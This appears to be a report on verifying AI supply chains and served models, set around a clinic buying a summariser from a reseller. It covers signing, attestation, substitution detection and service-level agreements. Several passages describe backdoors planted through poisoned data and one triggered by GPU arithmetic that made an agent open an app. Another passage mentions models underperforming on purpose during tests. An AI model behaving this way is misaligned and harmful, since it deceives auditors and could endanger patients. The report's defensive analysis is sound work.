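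Signed build records for models are at an earlier stage of adoption. When CoSAI published its guidance in September 2025, the OpenSSF library could sign a model's files, and support for signed provenance was planned for later releases. Sigstore runs a separate project that generates SLSA provenance for models built on GitHub or Google Cloud. The clinic can reasonably insist on a signed manifest today, but it may have to negotiate for a build record.

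### A genuine signature on a bad model

CoSAI acknowledges that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. A model that was already harmful when the publisher signed it will still pass the signature check.

Plexal and GCSCC describe three ways a backdoor can get in before a model is signed. A supplier's training data may contain planted text, as in the Anthropic experiment where 250 documents were enough to create a backdoor. An attacker may upload a poisoned model to a hub, where a developer finds it and builds on it. Or someone may tamper with the fine-tuning data, possibly after the model has passed its safety checks. In each case, an honest company could sign the finished model without knowing about the backdoor.

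Bills of materials and build records help mainly after someone has found the problem. The reseller's bill might correctly name the poisoned dataset, but nobody reading it would know the dataset was poisoned until someone discovered this. Rebuilding a quantised copy doesn't help if the original was malicious, because a faithful conversion also reproduces whatever the attacker put in the original. Liu and Tsai state that their method can't detect such attacks.

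Someone has to test the model to look for harmful behaviour. The tests should use the copy that the reseller will run, since quantisation alone can change how a model behaves.

### The same weights on different machines

In November 2026, the security company CertiK showed in *Weight2Shell* that even testing identical files may not be enough. Researchers connected Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to a modified open model and typed a greeting. The agent opened the Calculator app when the model ran on a Mac, but only replied politely when it ran on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre GPU.

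The weight files on the two machines had the same SHA-256 hash, and the model's code did not check which device it was on. The machines calculate slightly differently with extremely small numbers, and the researchers had trained the model so that this difference decided whether it would request a command. Calculator was a harmless stand-in for any command the agent had permission to run.

A signature would have been valid on both machines. A tester who used only the A100 would have seen a polite reply and might have approved the model for use on the Mac. CertiK built the model for this demonstration and compared only two machines, so the result doesn't show that ordinary models' behavior differs dangerously between chips. But it does show that a model can behave differently on two machines even when the hash of its weights is the same.

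CertiK advises auditing a model where it will run. For the reseller, this means testing on the same type of chip, with the same numerical precision and serving software as the live service, and testing again when any of these changes. The clinic can also send invented notes through the live service, which tests the model on the chip, precision and software in use even if the clinic doesn't know what they are. If the provider offers hardware attestation, the clinic's client can check that somebody has tested the model on that type of GPU.

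### Binding a dataset or a test result to a signed claim

Suppose the reseller says its fine-tuned model scored 90% on a test of medical summaries. The reseller could sign this statement, but the clinic would still have to trust that the reseller ran the test honestly. Property attestation replaces some of that trust with evidence from hardware. A program in a TEE runs the training or test, and the chip signs a report that ties the result to the inputs.

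Laminator, an earlier system, did this for classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. It ran everything inside Intel SGX, a TEE that protects a single program on the processor. Large language models need GPUs, and their training data may not fit in protected memory. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to these models, using a processor with Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100 GPU.

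For a test of the reseller's model, PAL\*M would work like this:

1. The party requesting the test names the model and the test data, and sends a nonce.
2. The program in the TEE hashes the model, its tokenizer and the test data as it loads them.
3. It runs the test and hashes the score.
4. It puts the nonce, the type of operation and the hashes into the report, together with evidence from the GPU, and the chip signs it.

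The clinic, as the verifier, receives the signed report and the score, but not the model or the test data. It checks the signature, the program's measurement and the GPU's evidence, as it would for any hardware attestation. It then compares the hashes with reference values from someone it trusts. For example, a medical association could publish the hash of a test that its doctors have approved, without publishing the questions.

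Training is harder to cover than a test, because the program reads records from an ordinary disk in random order. The machine's operator could alter a record after the program had hashed the dataset but before training used it. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record d when the program reads it, together with its position i, and multiplies the results:

H = h(d₁ ‖ 1) × h(d₂ ‖ 2) × … × h(dₙ ‖ n)

The program does the multiplication modulo a large prime number, so the total stays a fixed size. Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so H doesn't depend on the order in which training read the records. If the operator swaps two records, H changes because their positions no longer match.

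The table gives the extra time these measurements took, compared with running the same task in the same TEE without them. It doesn't include the time the TEE itself adds.

| Task | What the signed report ties together | Extra time, data in protected memory | Extra time, data on disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing statistics on a dataset | Dataset and statistics | 0.02% | 74% |
| Training GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | Data, settings, model design, tokenizer and finished model | 0.01% | 6% |
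| Fine-tuning models of about 4 to 8 billion parameters | Starting model, data, settings, tokenizer and finished model | 0.2% or less | About 2% or less |
| Testing the same models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | Model, tokenizer, test data and score | 1–3% | 8–13% |

Hashing a record from disk takes about 2.5 milliseconds, whatever the task. That is about 6% of the 43 milliseconds it takes to train on a record and about 60% of the 4 milliseconds it takes to compute simple statistics.

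PAL\*M can also tie a single answer to a prompt and a model, but this is slow when the program hashes the whole model for one request. With Llama 3.1 8B, a test of single requests took 43.3 seconds instead of 14.5. Spreading the hashing time over a session of 50 prompts reduced the extra time to 13%. Chantasantitam and colleagues report an overhead below 11% for common operations, but they divide the extra time by the total time, including the measurements, which gives lower percentages than those here.

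The clinic may find this most useful for checking the reseller's promise of differential privacy. The signed report on fine-tuning includes a hash of the training settings, and those settings can include the clipping limit and the amount of noise. The program's measurement identifies the training code. An expert who has the settings and the code could check that the reseller ran the private procedure it described, on a dataset with a particular hash.

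A hash of a confidential dataset is useful to the clinic only if someone trustworthy has inspected the data and vouches for the hash. The report also covers only the run that produced it, so the reseller could secretly train a second model on the same notes without any protection.

The weakest assumption is that nobody physically tampers with the hardware. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude such attacks from their threat model. When the clinic sends notes to a TEE, a physical attacker is usually an outsider or a dishonest employee. But in property attestation, the company that benefits from a false report may own the machine and have months to tamper with it. A report from a machine in an independent data centre is therefore much better evidence than one from a machine in the reseller's own office. Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need to trust the hardware, but they require far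 more computation.

### Signed benchmark scores

Testing a private model is also difficult because the developer doesn't want to share the weights, and the auditor doesn't want to share the test questions, which the developer could train the model to answer. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes that both parties load the weights and questions into a TEE that neither controls. This system audits a model's behaviour, whereas Imamura's similarly named system audits source code.

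The developer and the auditor each check the report from the trusted execution environment (TEE) and encrypt their data. The developer then sends the model, and the auditor sends the test questions and the scoring code. Inside the TEE, the scoring code runs in a sandbox, a restricted area from which it can't interfere with the rest of the program, and returns one overall score. The TEE then signs a statement linking the hashes of the model, the code and the questions to the score, and publishes it in a transparency log. Later, a server can load the model in a TEE and run it only if its hash matches the audited one.

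The prototype ran a quantised version of Llama 3.1 8B in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which have no GPU. The researchers ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, summarisation and toxic language. They compared the TEE with an ordinary processor using the same number of cores, and with an NVIDIA L40S GPU running the model at higher precision.

| | TEE | Ordinary processor | GPU |
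|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Score on the general knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The TEE therefore cost 2.2 times as much as the ordinary processor and about 48 times as much as the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues report a GPU ratio of 21.7, but that figure compares the GPU with the ordinary processor rather than the TEE. At these rates, auditing a million tokens would cost $58 and take more than six days in the TEE, compared with $1.20 and 83 minutes on the GPU.

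Most of the difference comes from the lack of a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a version on a protected GPU could reduce the overhead to about five times. That estimate now looks cautious, since the protections on the *OpenPcc* server slowed text generation by a median of less than 4%, and PAL\*M has already run signed tests on a protected H100. For models that fit on one GPU, overhead should no longer be the main obstacle.

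It is harder to establish whether the score means anything. A valid signature shows that a particular program gave a particular model this score on these questions. It doesn't show that the questions were well chosen or that the program marked the answers sensibly. In the prototype, the general knowledge score rises from 51.4% to 57.4% if the scorer ignores answers it could not read, and either score could carry a valid signature.

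A signed score also has the same margin of error as any other. With 500 questions, a score of 51.4% has a 95% confidence interval of about 47% to 56%. The 1.2-point difference between the TEE and the ordinary processor could easily be due to chance, so a developer that advertised such a lead over a competitor would mislead customers even if the signed scores were genuine.

A benchmark can also measure the wrong thing. The summarisation test scored each summary by its similarity to a reference summary. A summary that gave ten times the correct dose might differ from the reference by a single character and still score well. Some models may also underperform on purpose during tests, a risk that Schnabl and colleagues mention, and the signed result would then contain a misleading score.

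The audited model may not be the deployed one, either. The protocol lets a developer have a quantised version audited and then deploy the full model, with a signed record that the quantised version came from the full one. The record is accurate, but the two versions can behave differently. CertiK's demonstration is another reason to doubt that a score from one kind of chip applies to another. The clinic should ask for a score from the version and hardware that will summarise its notes.

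The clinic could even act as the auditor and supply the test. Its doctors could invent 200 patient notes, mark the facts that a summary must include, and load them into the TEE. The reseller couldn't train on notes it had never seen. Keeping the notes secret would also prevent outsiders from spotting a badly designed test, so the clinic should first have a doctor from elsewhere review the notes and the marking scheme.

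## Checking which model produced an answer

The clinic's second claim requires every answer to come from the model version named in the contract. For some or all requests, a reseller could return text from a smaller model, an older release or a quantised copy and bill the clinic for the original. It could also add hidden instructions that change how the right model behaves. Neither a signature on the model's files nor a valid hardware attestation rules out these changes on its own.

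Two studies in 2026 tested whether gateways, which are services that resell access to well-known models, were substituting other models. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on answers from the official services, then put the same 55 questions to ten commercial gateways, five times each. The classifier labelled 97% of the official service's GPT-5 answers as GPT-5. At the nine gateways that offered the model, the share ranged from 13% to 97%. The paper doesn't name the gateways, its results cover only one period, and a low share isn't enough to determine why the answers differed.

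*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 of 24 endpoints from unofficial resellers failed a fingerprint test, which matches a model's answers to those of known models. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 looked most like GLM-4-9B, a small open model. The test wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases when the researchers ran it on endpoints they had set up themselves. At that rate, fewer than one of 24 honest endpoints would fail on average. One endpoint sold as GPT-5-mini looked like the larger GPT-5, so saving money doesn't explain every failure.

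The most worrying result for a clinic is that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of questions in a medical exam correctly through Google's own service but about 37% through each of three resellers. The fingerprints still matched Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the lower score alone doesn't show that the resellers substituted another model. The clinic should test the quality of the summaries as well as the identity of the model, since a reseller can make the right model's answers worse.

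The clinic can choose among several checks of identity.

| Check | What the customer needs | What it can catch | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing text | Answers, plus the weights or a trusted service to compare with | A different model that answers enough of the requests | Under $0.16 in fees and a few GPU-minutes for 200 requests |
| Tracking log probabilities | An interface that returns them | Small changes over time | About $0.14 a year per endpoint |
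| Replaying answers | The weights, and preferably the provider's random seed | Quantisation and wrong settings | One pass through the model per answer |
| Activation fingerprints | The weights and the provider's cooperation | The wrong model or precision, from very little text | The same pass, plus 258 bytes per 32 tokens |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A provider that can produce one | Any departure from the proven computation | Many minutes per token |
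| Attested output | A provider that uses a TEE | Answers that the approved operation did not produce | Up to about twice the running time, for small models |

### What text alone can reveal

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested the main ways to detect model substitution and tried to defeat each one. They first trained classifiers to tell a model's answers from those of its own quantised copies. Across four models and two kinds of quantisation, with 10,000 training examples for each version, accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, no better than chance. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier had reached about 98% accuracy in telling apart unrelated models and 80% for different sizes of model from the same family.

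Asking the model to identify itself worked even less well. The models could name their family and developer, but gave the right size or precision less than 5% of the time. A hidden instruction such as "You are LLaMA" often made another model give a false name.

Model equality testing is a statistical test that compares a batch of answers from the service with a batch from a trusted copy. It measures how often answers agree, token by token, within the same batch and between different batches. The two rates should be similar if both batches come from the same model. For smaller models, the test detected 8-bit quantisation less than 20% of the time. It did better on larger models, but when Cai and colleagues took only 20% of the answers from the quantised copy, it raised an alarm about 5% of the time, the same as its false alarm rate for an honest service.

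Benchmarks failed to distinguish the quantised copies from the original models because the copies scored nearly as well. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on the MMLU exam, and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8%. On a harder science test, the copy scored higher than the original. A dishonest provider can also recognise a public benchmark and send those questions to the right model, so the clinic should test with invented notes that look like its normal traffic.

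### Separating substitution from honest settings

An honest provider's answers can also differ from a reference copy, because it chooses settings that it may not publish. One is the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words. Others discourage repetition or add default instructions. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, use the fact that such settings shift all of a service's answers together, whereas a substitute model produces individual answers that stand out. Their audit takes four steps:

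1. The auditor sends 200 different prompts and collects the answers.
2. The auditor runs the named model on a trusted machine and scores how surprising each answer is to it.
3. A program finds the one temperature that brings the scores of the whole batch closest to zero in total. This absorbs most of the provider's settings.
4. The program counts the answers that still score above 3 and flags the service if there are more than honest settings would produce. In one version of the test, the limit was 5 out of 200.

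The score of an answer is

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

where sₜ is the surprise of the token at position t, meaning minus the logarithm of the probability that the named model gave it. Hₜ is the average surprise that the model itself would produce at that point, and σₜ² is the variance. An answer that the named model wrote should score near zero, and one above 3 should be rare.

On 26 honest endpoints, the false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. The table shows how often the audit caught a service that used a substitute for the open model Qwen3.8-27B in 10% of its answers.

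| Substitute | Answers up to 30 tokens | Answers up to 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another family | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller sibling | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| The same release, from the developer's platform | 42% | 0% |

This is a large improvement on model equality testing. In the same comparison, an adapted version of that test caught none of the 10% substitutions. But a reseller could still escape detection if it quietly kept serving last year's version or used a heavily quantised copy. With short answers, endpoints that served 4-bit copies passed almost every audit. With longer answers, the audit never flagged 4-bit copies of Qwen and flagged those of Google's Gemma between 2% and 53% of the time.

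### When the weights are secret

The *API-TAIL* audit needs the weights, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish for their main models. For these models, the clinic can compare the reseller's service with the developer's official one. *KBF* (2026) does this with questions near the limit of what a model can answer. Across 16 endpoints from eight model families, it detected all 155 substitutions tested and rejected none of 16 honest controls. With only 16 controls, a test with a 17% false alarm rate would still have a 5% chance of rejecting none.

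Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, ask a service for random digits or strings instead. Models are bad at randomness, and each has its own habits. Their system, IRIS, learns what the official model's strings look like and marks as a "tell" any string that the model would rarely produce. It can then estimate the share of requests that went to a substitute:

ε = (f − α) / (q − α)

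Here f is the share of the suspect service's answers that contain tells, and α and q are the same share for the official model and the substitute. If the official model produces tells 2% of the time, the substitute 42% and the reseller 14%, the reseller is sending 0.12 / 0.40, or 30%, of requests to the substitute. An estimate like this would help the clinic claim a refund. For pairs of models different enough to test, IRIS detected 30% substitution 85% of the time on average, with a false positive rate of 1.7%. For substitutes that had already been studied, it estimated the share of substituted requests to within four percentage points.

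IRIS also flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers that served the same model, because they had quantised it differently or used different GPU software. A flag therefore doesn't prove fraud, but it is a reason to question the reseller. A clean result doesn't rule out fraud either, because requests for random digits look nothing like patient notes and a reseller could pick them out. The paper also cites work in which researchers fine-tuned a weaker model to pass fingerprint tests.

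### Log probabilities

Before picking each token, a model gives every possible token a probability. Some interfaces return the logarithms of the highest ones, called log probabilities. These contain much more information than the chosen word. For example, a quantised copy may write the same word as the original but give it a probability of 0.61 instead of 0.64. Cai and colleagues consider log probabilities the strongest evidence that software alone can provide, though they found the values also vary with the GPU and the serving software.

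Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, turned this into a cheap alarm. Every hour, they sent the single letter "x" to an endpoint, asked for one token back and recorded the log probabilities. They averaged each token's values over 24 requests, did the same for the next 24, and calculated

S = (1/n) Σ|aᵢ − bᵢ|

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the two averages for token i, and n is the number of tokens. Averaging removes most of the random variation. In laboratory tests the method detected changes as small as one step of fine-tuning. An hourly check would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for model equality testing.

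Researchers monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open models. Nobody confirmed what had changed. Two of the providers contacted replied that they could not share details, and one of them added that it makes changes regularly.

The method detects a change but can't identify the model. If the reseller substituted the model before the clinic's first measurement, there would be no later change to detect. The clinic should therefore take its first readings from the official service and compare the reseller's with those. The method also requires an interface that returns log probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on OpenRouter returned them. For the rest, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes how to detect changes from only the first word of the answer.

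### Why the same input can give different answers

One way to check which model produced an answer is to run the named model on the same note and see whether it writes the same summary. Cai and colleagues tried this with 100 questions and the randomness turned off, and the hosted services' answers never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copy of the model.

Rounding can make the same model give different answers to the same prompt. A computer stores each number to a limited precision, so the order of addition matters. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because each 4 is rounded away, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. A GPU adds up millions of numbers for each token, and the order can depend on how many other customers' requests it is processing in the same batch. The resulting differences are tiny, but occasionally two tokens are so nearly tied that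 such a difference determines which one the model writes. Everything after that token may then differ too.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, in which one prompt run 1,000 times without random sampling gave 80 different answers. The lab also showed how to prevent this variation with batch-invariant routines, which add numbers in the same order however many requests the GPU is handling. If the model, software and type of GPU also stay the same, the output is identical every time, so an auditor only has to check that two texts match. However, a provider may use several types of GPU and its own fast routines, so most audits still have to allow for some rounding differences.

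Karvonen and colleagues do so by replaying the provider's answer instead of writing a new one. The auditor feeds the note and the finished summary into the model, which calculates at every position what it would have written next. A near-tie then affects only one word. Most serving software picks the token i with the highest value of

ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ

where ℓᵢ is the model's score for the token, T is the temperature and gᵢ is random noise generated from a starting number, the seed. An auditor who knows the seed can reproduce the noise. In the tests, more than 98% of an honest provider's tokens matched exactly, and the rest had usually lost by a small margin. A wrong model produces more and larger gaps.

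This method could identify 4-bit quantisation almost perfectly from 300 tokens, about the length of one summary. A subtler shortcut, storing the model's working memory at 8-bit precision, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. If the provider won't share its seed, the auditor can send test prompts with the temperature set to zero, which removes the noise. An auditor can already do this with any open model, but only a closed model's developer, or someone it trusts with the weights, can replay that model's answers.

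### Activation fingerprints

If the provider cooperates, an auditor can get by with much less text. As a model processes a note, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Another model's activations would be different even where it chose the same word. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, record a small part of them:

1. Every 32 tokens, the provider's software finds the 128 largest activations in the last layer. Rounding affects large values least.
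2. It encodes their positions and values as the coefficients of a polynomial, which take up 258 bytes. A 300-token summary needs about 2.6 kilobytes.
3. The auditor runs the note and the summary through the named model, finds the largest activations and compares them with the provider's, allowing for small differences.

The provider had to run the model once for each token in the answer. The auditor already has the whole text and can run the model over it in a single pass, which Karvonen and colleagues say often processes text three to five times as fast. This makes it practical to recheck a sample of answers.

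Ong and colleagues report that their method caught every change of model, prompt or precision in their experiments, without false alarms. Karvonen and colleagues, however, say that method's fixed thresholds miss small deviations such as quantisation. Their own fingerprint, which compresses activations with a random projection, could identify 4-bit quantisation almost perfectly from two to four tokens.

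Neither fingerprint proves that the named model wrote the answer. A provider could have a cheap model write the answer and then run the text through the named model once to get genuine activations. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this would cost as much as the cheat was meant to save. But by their own figures, a single pass is often several times cheaper than writing the text, so the provider could still save money. Replaying the answer with the seed detects this cheat, because the named model would have picked different words.

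### How many answers to recheck

If the reseller substitutes 5% of answers and an auditor rechecks 100 chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%

The clinic sends 5,000 notes a month, so this means rechecking one in fifty. The result depends mainly on how many notes are rechecked and hardly at all on how many are sent.

| Share of answers substituted | 100 rechecked | 300 rechecked |
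|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 95% |
| 5% | 99.4% | More than 99.99% |
| 10% | More than 99.99% | More than 99.99% |

These figures assume that the recheck is always correct. If it wrongly flags 1% of honest answers, 100 checks of an honest reseller will produce at least one false alarm 63% of the time. The clinic could act only on four or more flags. An honest reseller would then face a false accusation in about 2% of months, but the chance of catching 5% substitution would fall to about 85%.

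The provider also has to hand over the fingerprint or seed with every answer, before anyone chooses the sample. Otherwise it could run the right model only for the answers it knows the auditor will check. An auditor who replays real summaries has to read the patients' notes. The clinic can avoid this by mixing invented notes into its traffic and rechecking only those, provided the reseller can't tell them from real ones.

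### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would let the clinic check every answer without having the weights or trusting a chip. It has four parts:

1. **Commitment.** The provider publishes a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. It can't later switch to other weights without changing the value.
2. **Circuit.** Engineers rewrite the model's calculation as a long list of additions and multiplications on whole numbers, the form that proof systems need.
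3. **Proof.** The provider runs the model and produces a proof that the committed weights, applied to this note, give this answer.
4. **Verification.** The clinic's software checks the proof against the commitment, the note and the answer. A provider that used other weights has practically no chance of producing a valid proof.

The clinic still needs someone it trusts, such as the developer, to confirm that the commitment belongs to the model in the contract.

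The main obstacle is how long the proofs take. The largest language model in the results that Karvonen and colleagues collected in November 2025 is the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. A system called zkLLM took 986 seconds to commit to it and 803 seconds to prove one pass through the model. (Ong and colleagues describe the 803 seconds as the time to check the proof, but Chauvin and colleagues also say that generating one takes several minutes.) If every token needs its own proof, a 300-token summary would take 2.8 days, while the contract allows 20 seconds for the whole answer. Another system needed 2,646 seconds per token for the 7-billion-parameter version.

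Proofs of training are further from practical use. They would show that a provider trained a model on particular data by a particular method, such as the private fine-tuning that the reseller promised. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) cites overheads of 518 to 4,200 times the training time for logistic regression, a far simpler kind of model. At that rate, one hour of training would take between three weeks and six months to prove.

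### Tying an answer to the operation that produced it

Trusted hardware is much faster, but an ordinary attestation covers only what a machine loaded when it started. Suppose the provider keeps two approved models in one TEE, a large one for paying customers and a small one for free users, and the measurement covers both. If an attacker exploits a bug to redirect the clinic's request to the small model, the attestation stays valid.

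Chantasantitam and colleagues, who also built PAL\*M, address this with EVOLVE. Before the provider deploys its software, a tool rewrites the code so that a small monitor must approve almost every write to memory and every jump whose destination is set while the program runs. When the clinic requests the large model, the monitor allows only that model's code to write the answer. It keeps a flag that starts at 1 and drops to 0 if any other code tries to write it. At the end, the monitor puts the flag, along with hashes of the note and the answer, into a report that the chip signs. If the flag is 1, the clinic knows that the operation it requested ran and that nothing else altered the result.

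On an Intel TDX server, requests took 1.07 times as long on average with decision trees and 2.13 times as long with multi-layer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network. These numbers are a poor guide to the slowdown for a summariser, because the monitor checks code that runs on the CPU, while a large language model does most of its calculation on GPUs. The threat model also excludes physical attacks, as PAL\*M's did.

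### Proving that a filter ran

The reseller might also promise to pass every summary through a safety filter, such as one that holds back any summary with a dose that isn't in the note. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) shows how to prove that such a filter ran. The developer puts an open-source filter inside a TEE, in a program that handles everything going into and out of the developer's private AI agent. For each answer, the hardware report includes a hash of the question and the answer. The user checks the report like any other hardware attestation and recomputes the hash.

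The researchers made 210 attempts to cheat by changing the filter's code, the signed report or the answer, and the check caught them all. Generating and filtering answers took 25% to 38% longer with a trusted execution environment (TEE) than without one. Signing the report added a tenth of a second.

A valid report doesn't mean the answer is safe. In the tests, one of the filters, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of unsafe content. Because the filter's code is public, a dishonest developer can also search for harmful answers that get past it. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising the system as proof of safety. If the reseller offers such a report, the clinic should ask how many wrong doses the filter missed when doctors tested it.

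The report doesn't identify the model either. The prototype sent its requests to GPT-5.1 and other outside services, and users had to decide whether to trust those services. But the attested code specifies which service it contacts and can check that service's certificate. A reseller could use the same design for its gateway to prove that it passed the clinic's note to the developer's official service and returned the answer unchanged. The clinic would then no longer have to trust the reseller, though it would still have to trust the developer to run the right model.

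## Judging availability

An attested gateway can prove that it passed the clinic's note to the right service, but not that it will be running tomorrow. The operator of a trusted execution environment (TEE) can still switch the machine off or disconnect it from the network at any time.

The clinic therefore has to judge availability from a record of past failures, a contract that states what the supplier owes when the service fails, and a rehearsal in which someone breaks part of the service on purpose and times the recovery.

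### What the suppliers promise

Some contracts explicitly allow the provider to switch the service off. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* let Anthropic suspend a customer's access if, for example, it reasonably believes that someone is attacking the service or that one of the customer's users has broken its rules. Anthropic accepts no liability for the consequences. The clinic could therefore lose its summaries because one of the reseller's users broke the rules. The terms also forbid resale without Anthropic's approval, so the clinic should ask the reseller for proof of that approval.

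Whether a customer has a service-level agreement (SLA) depends on the company and on how the customer pays.

| Company | Pay-as-you-go customers | Customers who reserve capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Best-effort availability" | 99.5% target, for existing commitments only |
| OpenAI | No published uptime SLA | 99.9% for enterprise customers |
| Google | 99.5%, or 95% for some models | Adds a speed target for three older models |
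| Microsoft | 99.9% | Adds a speed target |

Anthropic no longer sells the tier with the 99.5% target, and Anthropic's *Service tiers* excludes the newest models from it, including Claude Opus 5.5. In OpenAI's *Scale Tier for API Customers*, the 99.9% promise comes with capacity that the customer reserves for one model for at least 30 days. One unit of GPT-5.5 costs $750 a day, or $22,500 for the minimum term. Other customers can pay extra for faster processing, but OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ* gives no speed guarantee for GPT-6 Astra. The company's help centre still promises that it "will be publishing SLAs", in OpenAI's *Is there an SLA for latency guarantees on the various engines?*

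Google and Microsoft give ordinary customers an SLA, but they define failure differently. Under Google Cloud's *Gemini Online Inference API on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Service Level Agreement*, a minute counts as downtime only if more than 5% of requests return a server error for at least five minutes in a row. A service could therefore fail 4% of requests all month, losing 200 of the clinic's 5,000 notes, or go down for four minutes in every hour, and still have 100% uptime. Microsoft (2025) calculates the share of requests that fail in each minute and averages it over 30 days. Redress Compliance, a consultancy, still listed Microsoft's 99.9% figure in October 2026.

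The table applies these definitions, and the clinic's own, to a 78-minute disruption on a weekday morning, the same length as Claude's incident on 23 November. It assumes a steady flow of requests and a 30-day month.

| Promise | Every request fails | Half of requests fail |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 99.5% | 99.82%, kept | 99.82%, kept |
| Microsoft, 99.9% | 99.82%, broken | 99.91%, kept |
| Clinic, 99.5% in opening hours | 99.38%, broken | 99.69%, kept |

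Microsoft's formula treats a minute without requests as a minute without errors, which works against small customers. The clinic sends 5,000 notes in the 12,600 minutes it is open, so if they arrive at random, about two-thirds of those minutes have no requests. If the clinic had its own Microsoft account, the service could fail completely for about 2 hours 12 minutes before the clinic's uptime fell below 99.9%. An automated test request every minute would reduce this to 43 minutes.

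Microsoft and Google both exclude errors caused by exceeding a quota, so heavy use on a Monday morning can stop the clinic's summaries without breaching the SLA. Microsoft also excludes a monthly maintenance window and, unless the customer has a specific speed guarantee, slow responses. Google's speed target applies only to reserved capacity and covers how fast the text appears after the first word of the answer. A summary that took a minute to start could therefore meet the target but miss the clinic's 20-second limit.

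The compensation is small. Google credits 10% of the month's bill for uptime between 99% and 99.5%, and never more than 50%. Microsoft credits 10% or 25%. With both companies, the credit is the customer's only remedy. Customers must claim it and give details of the failure within 30 days for Google and 60 for Microsoft.

A customer who buys an AI service through a reseller may get no compensation for an outage. When someone resells Google's service, Google applies any credit for downtime to the reseller's order. CometAPI resells AI models, and its *SLA & Service Availability* excludes its suppliers' failures from its own downtime. A clinic that bought on these terms could lose a morning's work while only the reseller received compensation. The clinic's contract should therefore count failures anywhere on the route, including at the supplier, as the clinic's own software measures them.

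### Combining the promises

An uptime of 99.9% allows 43 minutes of downtime in 30 days, and 99.5% allows 216. A note has to pass through the reseller's gateway, the inference provider's software and the cloud host's machines. If they achieve 99.9%, 99.5% and 99.9%, and fail independently, the service works for

0.999 × 0.995 × 0.999 ≈ 99.3%

of the time, which leaves about five hours of downtime. If every failure at the gateway and the cloud host happened while the provider was also down, the figure would be 99.5%, so the whole chain can't do better than its worst link. A reseller that promises the clinic 99.5% on the strength of these three figures is promising slightly more than they support.

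The hours that an availability promise covers also matter. A supplier that promises 99.5% over a whole month can have all 216 minutes of its allowed downtime on one Tuesday morning and still keep the promise. The clinic's contract covers only opening hours and allows 63 minutes of downtime.

A second host can greatly reduce downtime. If two hosts each work 99.5% of the time and fail independently, both are down for 0.005² of the time, so at least one works 99.9975% of the time. That leaves about 65 seconds of downtime a month. But if 10% of each host's downtime has a cause that stops both, the shared downtime alone is almost 22 minutes a month.

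Failures that affect several regions at once are common enough to matter. Pingoru's *Azure Status Alert* (2026) relays a Microsoft alert listing seven regions where the Azure OpenAI service degraded for about 20 hours on 9 and 10 March 2026. They included UK South and Sweden Central, so a reseller using one to back up the other could have had trouble with both throughout a London clinic's working day. According to Pingoru, the service also had delays and intermittent failures for almost seven and a half hours on 29 May, and Microsoft listed the affected region as "Global".

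A backup at another company avoids some of these causes, as long as the two companies don't rent machines from the same cloud. But the reseller's gateway is still a single point of failure. At 99.9% availability, the gateway alone is down for 43 minutes a month, no matter how many hosts it can route to.

### Status pages and outside measurements

Most public records of outages are based on the providers' own status pages. Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, studied failures and recovery at eight services from three companies. Their dataset, *LLM Service Outages and Incident Reports* (2024), covers OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI and ends in August 2024, so it predates the models the clinic would use now. It also contains only what the companies chose to publish. According to Nordic APIs' *API Reliability Report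 2026* (2026), status pages in general have this limitation, because each provider decides which incidents to list and how severe to call them.

Status pages are still useful for following one service over time. Anthropic reported about 99.05% availability for its API over the 90 days to late April 2026, or roughly 20 hours of disruption. Uptime Institute (2026), which studies data centre reliability, called this substandard for business use. By 26 August, the 90-day figure on Anthropic's status page had risen to 99.46%.

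Comparing companies is harder, because the result depends on what counts as an outage.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Uptime of programming interfaces on the status page, 90 days to September 2026 | 99.5% | 99.94% |
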